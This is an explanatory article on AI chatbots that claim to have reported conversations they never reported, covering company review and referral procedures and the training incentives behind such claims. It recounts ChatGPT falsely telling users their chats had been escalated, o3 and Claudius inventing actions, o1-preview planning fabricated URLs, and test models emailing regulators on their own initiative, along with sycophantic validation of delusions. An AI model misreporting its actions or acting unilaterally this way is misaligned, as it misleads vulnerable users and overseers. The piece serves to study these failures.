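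Referring a user to the right person is not enough by itself. When the fictional user proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, GPT-4o told him to consult the prescriber. But it also agreed that mood stabilisers were dulling his perception of the simulation, and suggested he log how the "deeper patterns and signals" came through without them. A patient who follows that advice will ask the prescriber the wrong question, and may already have decided what counts as a good answer.

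Nicholls and colleagues score four safety behaviours: challenging the delusion, showing concern for the user's wellbeing, lowering the emotional temperature, and referral, which means directing the user toward external support. The four scores rose and fell together very closely across the responses (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.94), so models that sent the user to real help usually questioned the belief as well. GPT-4o's suggestion to contact a paranormal investigator resembles a referral, but the model had already accepted the belief that a doctor would question.

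Torres had a real complaint about ChatGPT's advice on drugs and on jumping from a building, and it was worth taking to OpenAI and to a reporter whether or not the world was a simulation. The same wasn't true of the scheme with 12 other victims. But if ChatGPT had told him to send someone the conversation and ask what they made of it, the same recipients would have been a sound choice for the whole story, including the scheme.

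Contacting experts can help or harm users, depending on what they ask. Brooks told cryptographers that he had broken their codes, but he could have sent them the same theory and asked where the mistake was. This would do little harm even if a discovery were real, since anyone with a working attack on encryption can prove it by solving a puzzle, and an agency would want to see that proof before acting. If the discovery is false, the user finds out sooner and without having risked a professional reputation on it.

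Friends do not always correct a user's mistaken beliefs either. Early on, Brooks sent screenshots of his chats to four old friends, and their enthusiasm about the new mathematics encouraged him.

Brooks's two approaches to Gemini show how much the wording of a question can matter. Some days before the end, he ran his theories past it, and it told him that, if they were viable, he would have "a mind operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history." ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed, and Brooks was briefly comforted. On 24 May he realised that his earlier prompts had been leading. He opened a new Gemini chat, described the discovery as hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was incorrect. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

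## When do companies actually review a conversation or alert someone?

ChatGPT could not pass Brooks's complaint to anyone, but OpenAI's staff do read some conversations and occasionally alert someone outside the company. Their response depends mainly on whom the user seems likely to hurt.

### Threats to other people

OpenAI published its basic rule in August 2025, a month after Zane Shamblin's death, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). When its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

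By April 2026, OpenAI said it had two stages of human review. Reviewers first read the flagged messages alongside the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A second group investigates the most serious cases using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI also changed its wording from "may refer" to "we notify law enforcement" for conversations that show an imminent and credible risk to others. It no longer requires the user to have mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

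Banned users find out because their accounts stop working, and they can appeal. OpenAI does not promise to tell users when it has contacted the police, which is understandable because a warning could help someone who really was planning an attack.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many conversations they came from. The total therefore can't show whether the company refers too many people or too few, but referrals are clearly very rare for a product with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center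 for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its police referrals.

One referral that OpenAI cites as a success involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, the omission is serious, because anyone reading only Brooks's half of his conversation would have seen a man making wild claims about encryption without knowing that ChatGPT had supplied most of them.

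On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced another automatic step, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause the account after several such chats. The user will then see that a safety system has reacted, but not whether a person has read anything.

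### Distress and self-harm

OpenAI treated suicidal users differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT would encourage them to seek help and give them a hotline number. The company did not describe any way for staff to alert anyone else, so even a reviewer who had read Shamblin's messages on his last night would have had no published procedure for contacting his family.

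OpenAI has since added two kinds of alert for parents. Since autumn 2025, parental controls have let a parent link their account to a teenager's. If the detection system flags possible signs of acute distress and a human reviewer then sees them too, the parent may get an email, text or phone notification, but no access to the conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cases where it closes a teenager's account over violence, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. Constantin (2026) adds in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI is working on a similar alert for accounts it only pauses.

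A month later the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and it now automatically places users there if it estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. But the alerts go only to parents who have linked their accounts, so even when OpenAI correctly identifies a user as a teenager, it has nobody to notify if the parents haven't done this.

Linking an account may not be enough either. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute had testers explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, but no alerts came. The test can't show where the process stopped. The classifiers may have missed the messages, or reviewers may have read them and decided that a new account with no history did not suggest a child in danger.

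The second procedure is for adults. A user can nominate one other adult as a "trusted contact", who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out what happens next:

1. An automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
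3. Trained reviewers look at the situation, with a target of under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It includes no transcript.

This is the closest real equivalent of the promise that ChatGPT made to Shamblin, but it differs in ways a user can check. The user chooses the person who may get in touch, and the notice says only that OpenAI *may* contact that person. A user who has never nominated anyone can safely disbelieve a message saying that their contact is on the way. Users can't tell which program wrote such a message, though. OpenAI writes that "ChatGPT" warns the user and that "ChatGPT" sends the notification, using one name for both the language model and the software around it.

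| Route at OpenAI | What starts it | Who decides | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Automated flag | Reviewers | The account stops working; the user can appeal |
| Police referral | A flag that reviewers escalate | Investigators, with expert advice in hard cases | OpenAI does not promise to tell them |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress, or a ban over violence, on a linked teenager's account | Reviewers, for distress alerts | OpenAI does not promise to tell the teenager |
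| Alert to a trusted contact | Signs of serious self-harm risk in an enrolled adult | Reviewers | ChatGPT gives a warning before the review |
| Report of abuse | A person who writes to OpenAI | Staff | The outcome, "as appropriate" |

In OpenAI's descriptions, the model that is talking to the user starts none of these. The three kinds of alert also don't cover a delusional spiral as such. A man who believes he has broken the world's encryption, but doesn't threaten himself or anyone else, would not trigger an alert to his brother. OpenAI partly acknowledged this gap in August 2025. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and thinks he can drive around the clock, and admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger. It planned to make the model reply more sensibly, but did not mention involving another person.

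Other companies also mostly leave it to the user to seek help. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier on its Claude website checks for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner with links to helplines. Google warns Gemini users that human reviewers read some of their chats, but the reviewers do this to improve the product and may read a chat long after it has ended. In March 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, began offering parents a weekly email that shows how long their teenager spent on the service and with which characters, but not what anyone wrote.

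### The Tumbler Ridge account

When ChatGPT told Brooks that staff would review his conversation by hand, it implied that the review would lead to action. OpenAI's staff did review the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who shot and killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026.

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities" the June before the shooting, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. The police later confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

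According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to call the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that is suing OpenAI in another case, and its article relies here on press reports. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That concern deserves some weight, because with hundreds of millions of users, even a small rate of mistaken referrals would send police to a lot of homes.

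OpenAI has nonetheless said that it would now refer this account to the police. Its vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning", but that the account would meet the company's current criteria for referral (O'Leary, 2026). So the classifier had flagged the account and people had reviewed it. OpenAI did not alert the police because the account fell short of the threshold the company had set, which it has since changed.

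The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. A ban without a referral can therefore leave the company knowing less about a dangerous user than before, because the flags and human judgements stay with the old account.

Solomon asked Sam Altman to have OpenAI look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The request was reasonable because a looser threshold would otherwise help only with accounts flagged from then on. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the original decision was defensible, since almost everything publicly known about what the reviewers saw comes from OpenAI, which employed them. British Columbia's attorney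 general, Niki Sharma, said in September 2026 that the company had refused to give the province the chat history, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

### An account closed and reopened

OpenAI has also reversed a ban that its own systems had triggered. Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes the case on behalf of a San Francisco woman identified as Jane Doe. Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had come to believe after months of using ChatGPT that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot told him powerful forces were watching him and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". They say it also wrote dozens of mock-clinical reports on Doe, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent, and that he used the reports to harass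 her.

OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity on 28 August 2025, two days after it published its description of its review team. He appealed. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and had restored it.

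The sequence of events is fairly well supported, because he blind-copied Doe on these emails, but the explanation is much less certain. OpenAI did not tell him who had reversed the decision or why. Doe's lawyers write that a human member of the safety team reversed it, and that the account held conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe has no access to the chats and knows those titles from a screenshot that he sent her around 25 September. That was nearly four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the conversations may not have existed when the reviewer looked.

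The second title may not concern violence. The man listed his "scientific papers" for OpenAI, and one was on fetal asphyxiation caused by mothers' sleep apnea, which was part of his theory. A classifier could have misclassified hundreds of pages about mass suffocation as interest in chemical weapons, and a reviewer could then have correctly concluded that he was not building one. This is a guess, but it would explain why OpenAI apologised so quickly. It would also mean that the reviewer only had to resolve the flag about weapons and had no reason to ask whether the man was well.

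Two days after getting his account back, he still didn't have his paid subscription. He complained to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team and included a link to one of the reports about Doe. The team advised him to check that he was logged in to the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. He answered, "I NEED HELP VERY FAST, PLEASE. PLEASE CALL ME!" He said it was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them. According to Doe's lawyers, OpenAI restored the subscription and did not intervene.

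In January 2026 the man was arrested and charged with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The arrest suggests that he was dangerous. The lawyers also treat it as proof that the original flag was right, but a bomb threat in January is weak evidence that his August chats concerned weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI probably had its clearest opportunity to help Doe between August and January, when she wrote to the company herself.

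### Writing to the company

On 13 November 2025 the man sent OpenAI an email headed "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY". He wrote that he had uncovered a century of false medical literature on breathing and that government agencies had never answered him. He added that OpenAI should know about it "at the highest levels". The agencies that Brooks warned about encryption hadn't answered him either.

Doe forwarded the message the same day to the Trust and Safety address and the support desk. She named him as her stalker, described the reports he was sending to her family and colleagues, explained that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, and asked for a permanent ban. The next day, the support desk called her report "extremely serious and troubling" in an email signed only "Jomar", and said OpenAI was carefully reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

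When Brooks complained about psychological harm, he at first received advice on his name settings. The person Doe corresponded with understood her message immediately, but according to Doe, that made no difference.

OpenAI may have acted without telling Doe. Its *Transparency and content moderation* policy says it tells people who report a violation, "as appropriate", whether it has acted. But Doe could not safely wait to find out. On 30 and 31 December the man left her threatening voicemails, and on 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" If OpenAI had banned him, she would have wanted to know, if only because a ban might have made him angrier.

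The support desk can also mislead people about how to make a report. ZDNET found OpenAI's support bot describing a reporting feature that did not exist. The mistake resembles ChatGPT's false claims to Brooks but may be harder to catch, because a sensible user would ask the support desk whether ChatGPT had told the truth.

### Agents that can really send the message

In May 2025, Brooks could safely assume that ChatGPT had not contacted anyone when it said it had. That assumption is no longer safe for assistants in general, because many now have access to email.

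In tests, some models have used an email tool to contact the authorities. In May 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant inside a fictional drug company. It had access to the company's files and an email tool, and was instructed to act boldly. When it found evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial data, it wrote to the American drug regulator and copied in other agencies and a news organisation. The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench around a similar scenario, and models from several companies did much the same. The settings were artificial and no regulator received anything, but the models did make the tool calls, so the messages would have gone out if the email account had been live.

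The models in these tests had documents that, within the fiction, were real evidence of fraud. In a delusional spiral like Brooks's, a model has only the user's claims and its own earlier replies, but with an email tool it could act on those just as easily. An agent could contact the security agencies in a minute, whereas Brooks spent hours finding their addresses, attaching the files ChatGPT had prepared, and sending the emails himself. At any point in those hours, he might have hesitated or his brother might have walked in.

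OpenAI now sells agents of this kind, called "dots", which it introduced in September 2026. Each dot runs continuously on its own computer and works across the apps that a user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set rules for dots, and a separate check runs before they act. Such a check might well stop a message to the National Security Agency. But it also makes a new kind of false report possible, in which the agent tells the user it sent a message that the check blocked.

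Users of such agents should therefore check the record of tool calls, where the product shows one, before believing or dismissing a claim to have reported something. If the log has no call to an email tool, the agent sent no email. If there is a call, its result should confirm that the message was sent, and the connected account's sent folder should hold a copy. Even then, the user knows only that the message was sent. If an agent has written to OpenAI's support desk, the conversation is in an inbox, as Doe's warning was, and a person still has to act on it.

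## Why does a language model claim an action it did not take?

When Brooks told ChatGPT to prove that it was reporting itself, the model had only OpenAI's standing instructions and the recent part of the conversation. GPT-4o can take in roughly 100,000 words at a time, and the transcript ran to more than a million. The model's input included his accusations, ChatGPT's apology and its promise to escalate the matter, but no reporting tool, no confirmation that a report had arrived and no message from a moderator.

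ChatGPT wrote a detailed status report when a careful person in that position would have said he didn't know. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4o's training data nor the model itself, so outsiders can't trace a particular phrase to its origin. But the way developers build these models makes such an answer fairly likely.

### Learning from people who could file a report

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting it on an enormous amount of writing until it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. To write a reply, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so replies made of familiar phrases in a familiar order are more likely.

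Many exchanges between customers and support staff are available online. When a customer writes that something needs to be reported, the next message usually thanks them and says that the matter has gone to the right team. The employees who wrote those messages had usually just passed the matter on through a ticketing system, which a model that learns their wording does not have. Its training data will contain far fewer messages in which a support agent admits to having no way to pass a complaint on, because companies seldom employ support agents who can't.

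The details in ChatGPT's status report fit this explanation. The right-hand column of this table is inference.

| What ChatGPT told Brooks | What in the conversation called for it | Where such wording is common |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint was in a log and staff would take it seriously | A demand for a report | Replies from support desks |
| The Trust & Safety team had it | A complaint of harm, addressed to OpenAI | Technology companies' policies and job titles |
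| It was a "high-severity incident" | A series of serious failures | Engineers' incident tickets |
| Certain phrases raise a flag automatically | A demand for proof | Explanations of content moderation |
| The incident involved false validation and a distressed user | The conversation itself | No outside source needed |

Chatbots normally pick their tokens partly at random, so even a likely reply is not certain. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and recorded how various models answered. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3 percent of its new replies, compared with 86.2 percent of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The researchers had picked these conversations because the original replies were bad, so new replies were bound to look better.

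Brooks's transcript became famous for a similar reason. On another try, ChatGPT might have told him that it couldn't file reports, and nobody would have written about the conversation. But ChatGPT made the false claim several times, so the claim can't have been a very unlikely reply.

### What the model had no way of knowing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that after the first stage of training, a model will make up some facts even if all its training data was true. A model can handle words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the share of such patternless facts that a model gets wrong is at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least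 about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because each capital appears hundreds of times.

The flags on Brooks's conversation did not appear in the training data, because the conversation hadn't happened yet. The same is true of any tool that OpenAI might have added to ChatGPT after collecting the data.

The proof links a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in judging them. If a model sorts a mixture of statements, half true and half invented, its error rate when writing its own will be at least about twice its error rate in sorting, as long as there are many more wrong answers than right ones. That condition holds for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers, but not for "Have you reported this?", which has only one. With two possible answers, the error rate that the proof guarantees can't exceed one half, the same as a coin toss. The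 theory therefore explains why ChatGPT had no basis for an answer, but not why it favoured yes so strongly.

False reports also fall outside the theory because they can't be judged from the prompt and the reply alone. The words "I have flagged this", for example, would be true in a product with a working reporting tool. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) acknowledge such errors in an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and leave them out of their definition.

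ChatGPT had no information about automatic flags, but it had some evidence against its claim to Brooks that it had raised a flag itself. A tool call by the model would normally leave a trace in the text it reads, and there was none. The model would have had to notice this absence, though, and nothing in the conversation drew attention to it.

### Training that rewards pleasing answers

After the first stage, developers typically ask people to score or compare replies, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance. It adds that the problem gets worse when another language model does the grading.

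Suppose a user asks a chatbot to report a conversation, and a rater scores the reply. The rater gives 1 for a claim to have done it, if the rater believes the claim, and −1 for a lie that the rater catches. An honest "I cannot do that" gets 0.3, because it is truthful but disappointing. These numbers are invented. If the rater catches lies with probability q, the false claim earns on average

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

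The expected reward for lying is more than the 0.3 for honesty whenever q, the chance that the rater catches the lie, is below 0.35. So a rater who catches one lie in three still trains the chatbot to lie, even though they punish every lie they catch and give some credit for honesty.

In practice, raters could catch very few false claims. A rater who sees only the text can't tell a real report from a false one, and neither could Brooks. If raters caught one lie in ten, a false claim would earn an average reward of 0.8, and the penalty for a caught lie would have to rise from 1 to more than 6 before honesty earned a higher reward. It would be easier to show raters the record of tool calls, which would let them catch nearly every false claim.

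There is no public evidence that OpenAI's raters ever scored a reply like the one Brooks received, but the model may have learned to give one anyway. A model trained with higher scores for going along with thousands of ordinary requests could well do the same with a request it can't fulfil.

Kalai and colleagues make the related argument that tests of language models reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers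 choose between models partly on such scores, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

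This remedy would help less with false reports than with made-up birthdays. A guess on an exam earns a point only if it is right. ChatGPT's claim to have escalated the conversation could never have been right, so an examiner with the answer key would never have given it a point. Only someone who had no way to check the claim could have rewarded it. Another remedy has a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two versions disagreed, which reduced errors. This method can catch made-up birthdays because they tend to differ between attempts. But a model that almost always claims to have filed the report would usually give the same false answer twice, so the method would miss it.

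In April 2025, OpenAI saw the effect of rewarding approval when an update to GPT-4o that made more use of user feedback made the model absurdly flattering. The company withdrew the update within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes its later admission that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". The withdrawal came about a week before Brooks asked his question about pi, so the update can't fully explain what happened to him. The version he used still affirmed his uniqueness in more than 90 percent of its messages, according to classifiers that Adler ran. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of chatbot messages in their 19 logs.

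### The pull of a long conversation

By the time Brooks asked for a report, the conversation read like a thriller, with secret discoveries, government surveillance and a danger to the world's banks. Brooks had also just found out that ChatGPT was deceiving him. An urgent internal investigation would fit such a story better than a flat statement that ChatGPT has no reporting function.

ChatGPT had also just promised to escalate the conversation. When Brooks asked for proof, a claim about flags was consistent with its previous message, unlike an honest answer. Each false report then became part of the text the model used to write the next one. The model could contradict itself, and had already abandoned the whole theory of chronoarithmics under pressure from Brooks. But he was now pressing for evidence that the report existed, which pushed the model towards more detail.

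*DelusionEval* provides some evidence that the length of a conversation itself affects how models respond. The researchers gave models the same passage with more or less of the preceding conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and this rose to 41.1 percent with 350 extra messages.

Part of the effect of conversation length could come from a model imitating bad replies earlier in the conversation, so the researchers controlled for how often the same behaviour had already occurred. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 100 more messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and claims about the model's relationship with the user by about 6. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which suggests that long conversations affect the model in some way other than making it more eager to please. These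 effects are modest, and none of the figures measures false reports alone.

### Invented actions in experiments

Brooks's conversation can't show which of these causes mattered most, because they were all present at once. Experiments can remove some of them.

Shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested an early version without giving it a tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* describes how Transluce's researchers talked to o3 themselves, had another AI model hold many more conversations with it, and searched the transcripts for actions o3 claimed to have taken. When a tester asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave one that was not prime and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the tester pointed out the error, o3 blamed a slip in copying the number from its terminal. In another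 conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

The testers asked o3 ordinary technical questions, and it still claimed to have taken actions it had not, then defended those claims much as ChatGPT had when Brooks asked for proof. A long, emotional conversation may make such claims more likely, but they can occur without one.

Transluce suggested a further cause for reasoning models. OpenAI's software removes their private reasoning from the conversation before the next turn, so if a user then asks how o3 found a number, the model no longer has access to that reasoning. It has to reconstruct an answer, and programmers who are asked how they got a number usually say that they ran some code. Transluce found that invented actions were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models, which fits both this suggestion and the idea that training for correct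 final answers rewards bluffing.

OpenAI then tested the effect of rewards more directly. According to its GPT-5 system card, a safety document published in August 2025, the company gave the model impossible tasks, in some cases by disabling a tool or making it return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a related test, researchers removed the pictures from questions about pictures. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new rewards may not account for the whole drop. Still, such a large drop is hard to explain if false claims are inherent in predicting text.

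Models with working tools also invent events. For Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, helped set it up. The model's instructions described it as the owner, and the staff called it Claudius.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It later claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

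Claudius then recorded a meeting with security in its notes, though no such meeting had taken place. According to the notes, the team had told Claudius that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius passed this explanation on to the staff and went back to running the shop.

Claudius had tools and used them, so a missing tool can't be the only cause of invented actions. The address almost certainly came from its training data. The invented meeting seems to have served the same purpose as the automatic flag in ChatGPT's answer to Brooks. In both cases staff or users had pointed out a contradiction, and the model explained it away with an imaginary event inside the company.

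Anthropic says it doesn't know why the episode started or how Claudius recovered. The date might have prompted the model to behave oddly, as many people do on 1 April, and the episode ended at the end of that day. But it had begun the afternoon before, and Anthropic, which could read the model's notes, did not think Claudius had been joking.

### Why the advice names real people

ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation, but the agencies it told him to warn were real, and so was the reporter it recommended to Torres. The same process can produce both false claims and real names. The National Security Agency appears in many texts about encryption, so a model can easily learn its name. In stories, people who discover a dangerous secret often call the authorities or the press. A journalist known for writing about AI is a likely name to follow "you should contact" in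 a conversation about an AI with a secret.

Like birthdays, many contact details appear in training data once or never. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an AI Digest experiment in which several Claude models worked as agents with access to email. In two weeks, they tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists. Most of the messages contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached anybody because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

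Advice to contact someone also tends to please users because it is concrete and flatters them by implying that their problem is important. On his blog, Willison quotes a writer who describes ChatGPT telling people with ordinary technical problems that they have discovered something for journalists. The writer blames the big platforms for making it nearly impossible to reach a human, which leads people to take their problems to ChatGPT. If that is right, a chatbot may give an unsound referral even to a user who isn't deluded, by treating a broken account as a scandal.

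### Lie, confabulation or role-play?

People have described ChatGPT's answer to Brooks in three ways. The first is that it lied, meaning that it represented the truth somewhere and said the opposite to satisfy him. The second is that it confabulated, filling a gap with plausible material. The third is that it was playing a part, and its lines were true of the character but false of the software.

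A chat model is still continuing a text, which developers lay out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Training teaches the model what this assistant is like. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude that they had trained to have certain odd biases. An internal signal for those biases was active in all 100 short texts laid out as a dialogue with the assistant, but in only one of the same texts without that layout, so the biases belonged to the assistant character. Most of what a model has read about helpful assistants concerns people, who have laptops and colleagues and can report to a security office in person.

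Some false claims make much more sense as role-play than as lies. o3 told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. This would be a pointless lie, because nobody would believe it and the user gained nothing from hearing it, but a human researcher might say it. However, a model can also learn to make such claims because an automatic grader once scored them highly, whether or not they would fool a person. In that case the habit comes from training for reward, even though it looks like role-play.

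The best evidence that language models lie comes from reasoning models. In 2024 Futurism published an extract from the private reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview as it prepared a list of references with links. The model wrote that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". Most people would call this deception, because the model stated its limitation and then planned to hide it. GPT-4o did not write out any reasoning before it replied to Brooks, so his transcript could not contain a sentence like this even if GPT-4o were lying.

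Other evidence could separate the three:

- **The instructions.** Researchers could replay the conversation with a sentence stating that the model has no reporting tool. If it had only been filling a gap, the false claims should mostly stop. A model that had learned to please at any cost might carry on.
- **The frame.** They could ask the model to step outside the conversation and list its tools. A correct list would suggest that it had been acting a part or lying.
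- **The audience.** A liar has no reason to deceive his own diary. Claudius wrote the imaginary meeting in its notes, which counts somewhat against lying, although Anthropic's staff could read them.
- **The model's internals.** Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that signals inside a model carry information about whether its statements are accurate. OpenAI could look for such a signal while GPT-4o writes that it has raised a flag. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the model.

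Shamblin ran something close to the second test when he asked ChatGPT whether it could really bring in a human, and it said it couldn't. If the model had written the original promise, the correct answer was available to it all along, and a direct question was enough to elicit it. "Confabulation" would then be a slightly too generous term for his case. Brooks's direct questions, however, led to more false claims.

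Confabulation remains the best description of ChatGPT's claims about automatic flags, because it had no facts to hide. Its claim to have raised a flag by hand is harder to classify, because the text the model had been given contained some evidence against it. Role-play may explain why both claims sounded like those of a conscientious employee. Confabulation, deception and role-play don't exclude one another, and a model could confabulate in one sentence and deceive in the next.

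### Jacob Irwin's "self-report"

It might seem simpler to ask the chatbot. Jacob Irwin's mother did, and got a full confession.

Irwin was 30, lived in Wisconsin, and was on the autism spectrum, with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. It told him instead that he could bend time, according to The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). Futurism reports that doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms after he acted aggressively towards his sister. He left a psychiatric hospital after a day, against his doctors' advice, then threatened to jump from his mother's moving car and went back for 17 days. He was in hospital again in June and lost his job. His lawsuit is one of seven filed against OpenAI in one week of November 2025, according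 to Olson's *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (2025).

His mother found the chats and, without mentioning his illness, typed "please self-report what went wrong". ChatGPT answered that "by not pausing the flow or elevating reality-check messaging", it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode. According to Black Enterprise, ChatGPT also wrote that it had created "the illusion of sentient companionship" and blurred the line between role-play and reality.

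This was a rather good summary of the chats. ChatGPT recognised signs of mania without being told about them, which suggests that the signs were visible in the chats. But its explanation of its own behaviour, "I failed to interrupt", implies that it had a chance to notice the danger and let it pass. ChatGPT has no record of how it arrived at its earlier replies. It read the conversation as an outsider would and wrote a plausible first-person account of what had gone wrong.

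The question also asked for a confession, since it assumed that something had gone wrong and that ChatGPT was responsible. A model trained to please tends to accept both assumptions. A fair test would be to ask ChatGPT the same question about a harmless conversation. If it confessed again, its confession to Irwin's mother would be very weak evidence. Torres had already received a confession that mixed bad advice the chatbot had actually given with 12 imaginary victims.

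A confession also does not show that the model was lying before. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that ChatGPT can explain why it is wrong to encourage a user's delusions and still encourage them. Both the explanation and the encouragement are text that it has learned to produce in response to different prompts. A model's ability to state a rule when asked is poor evidence that the rule influenced its earlier replies.

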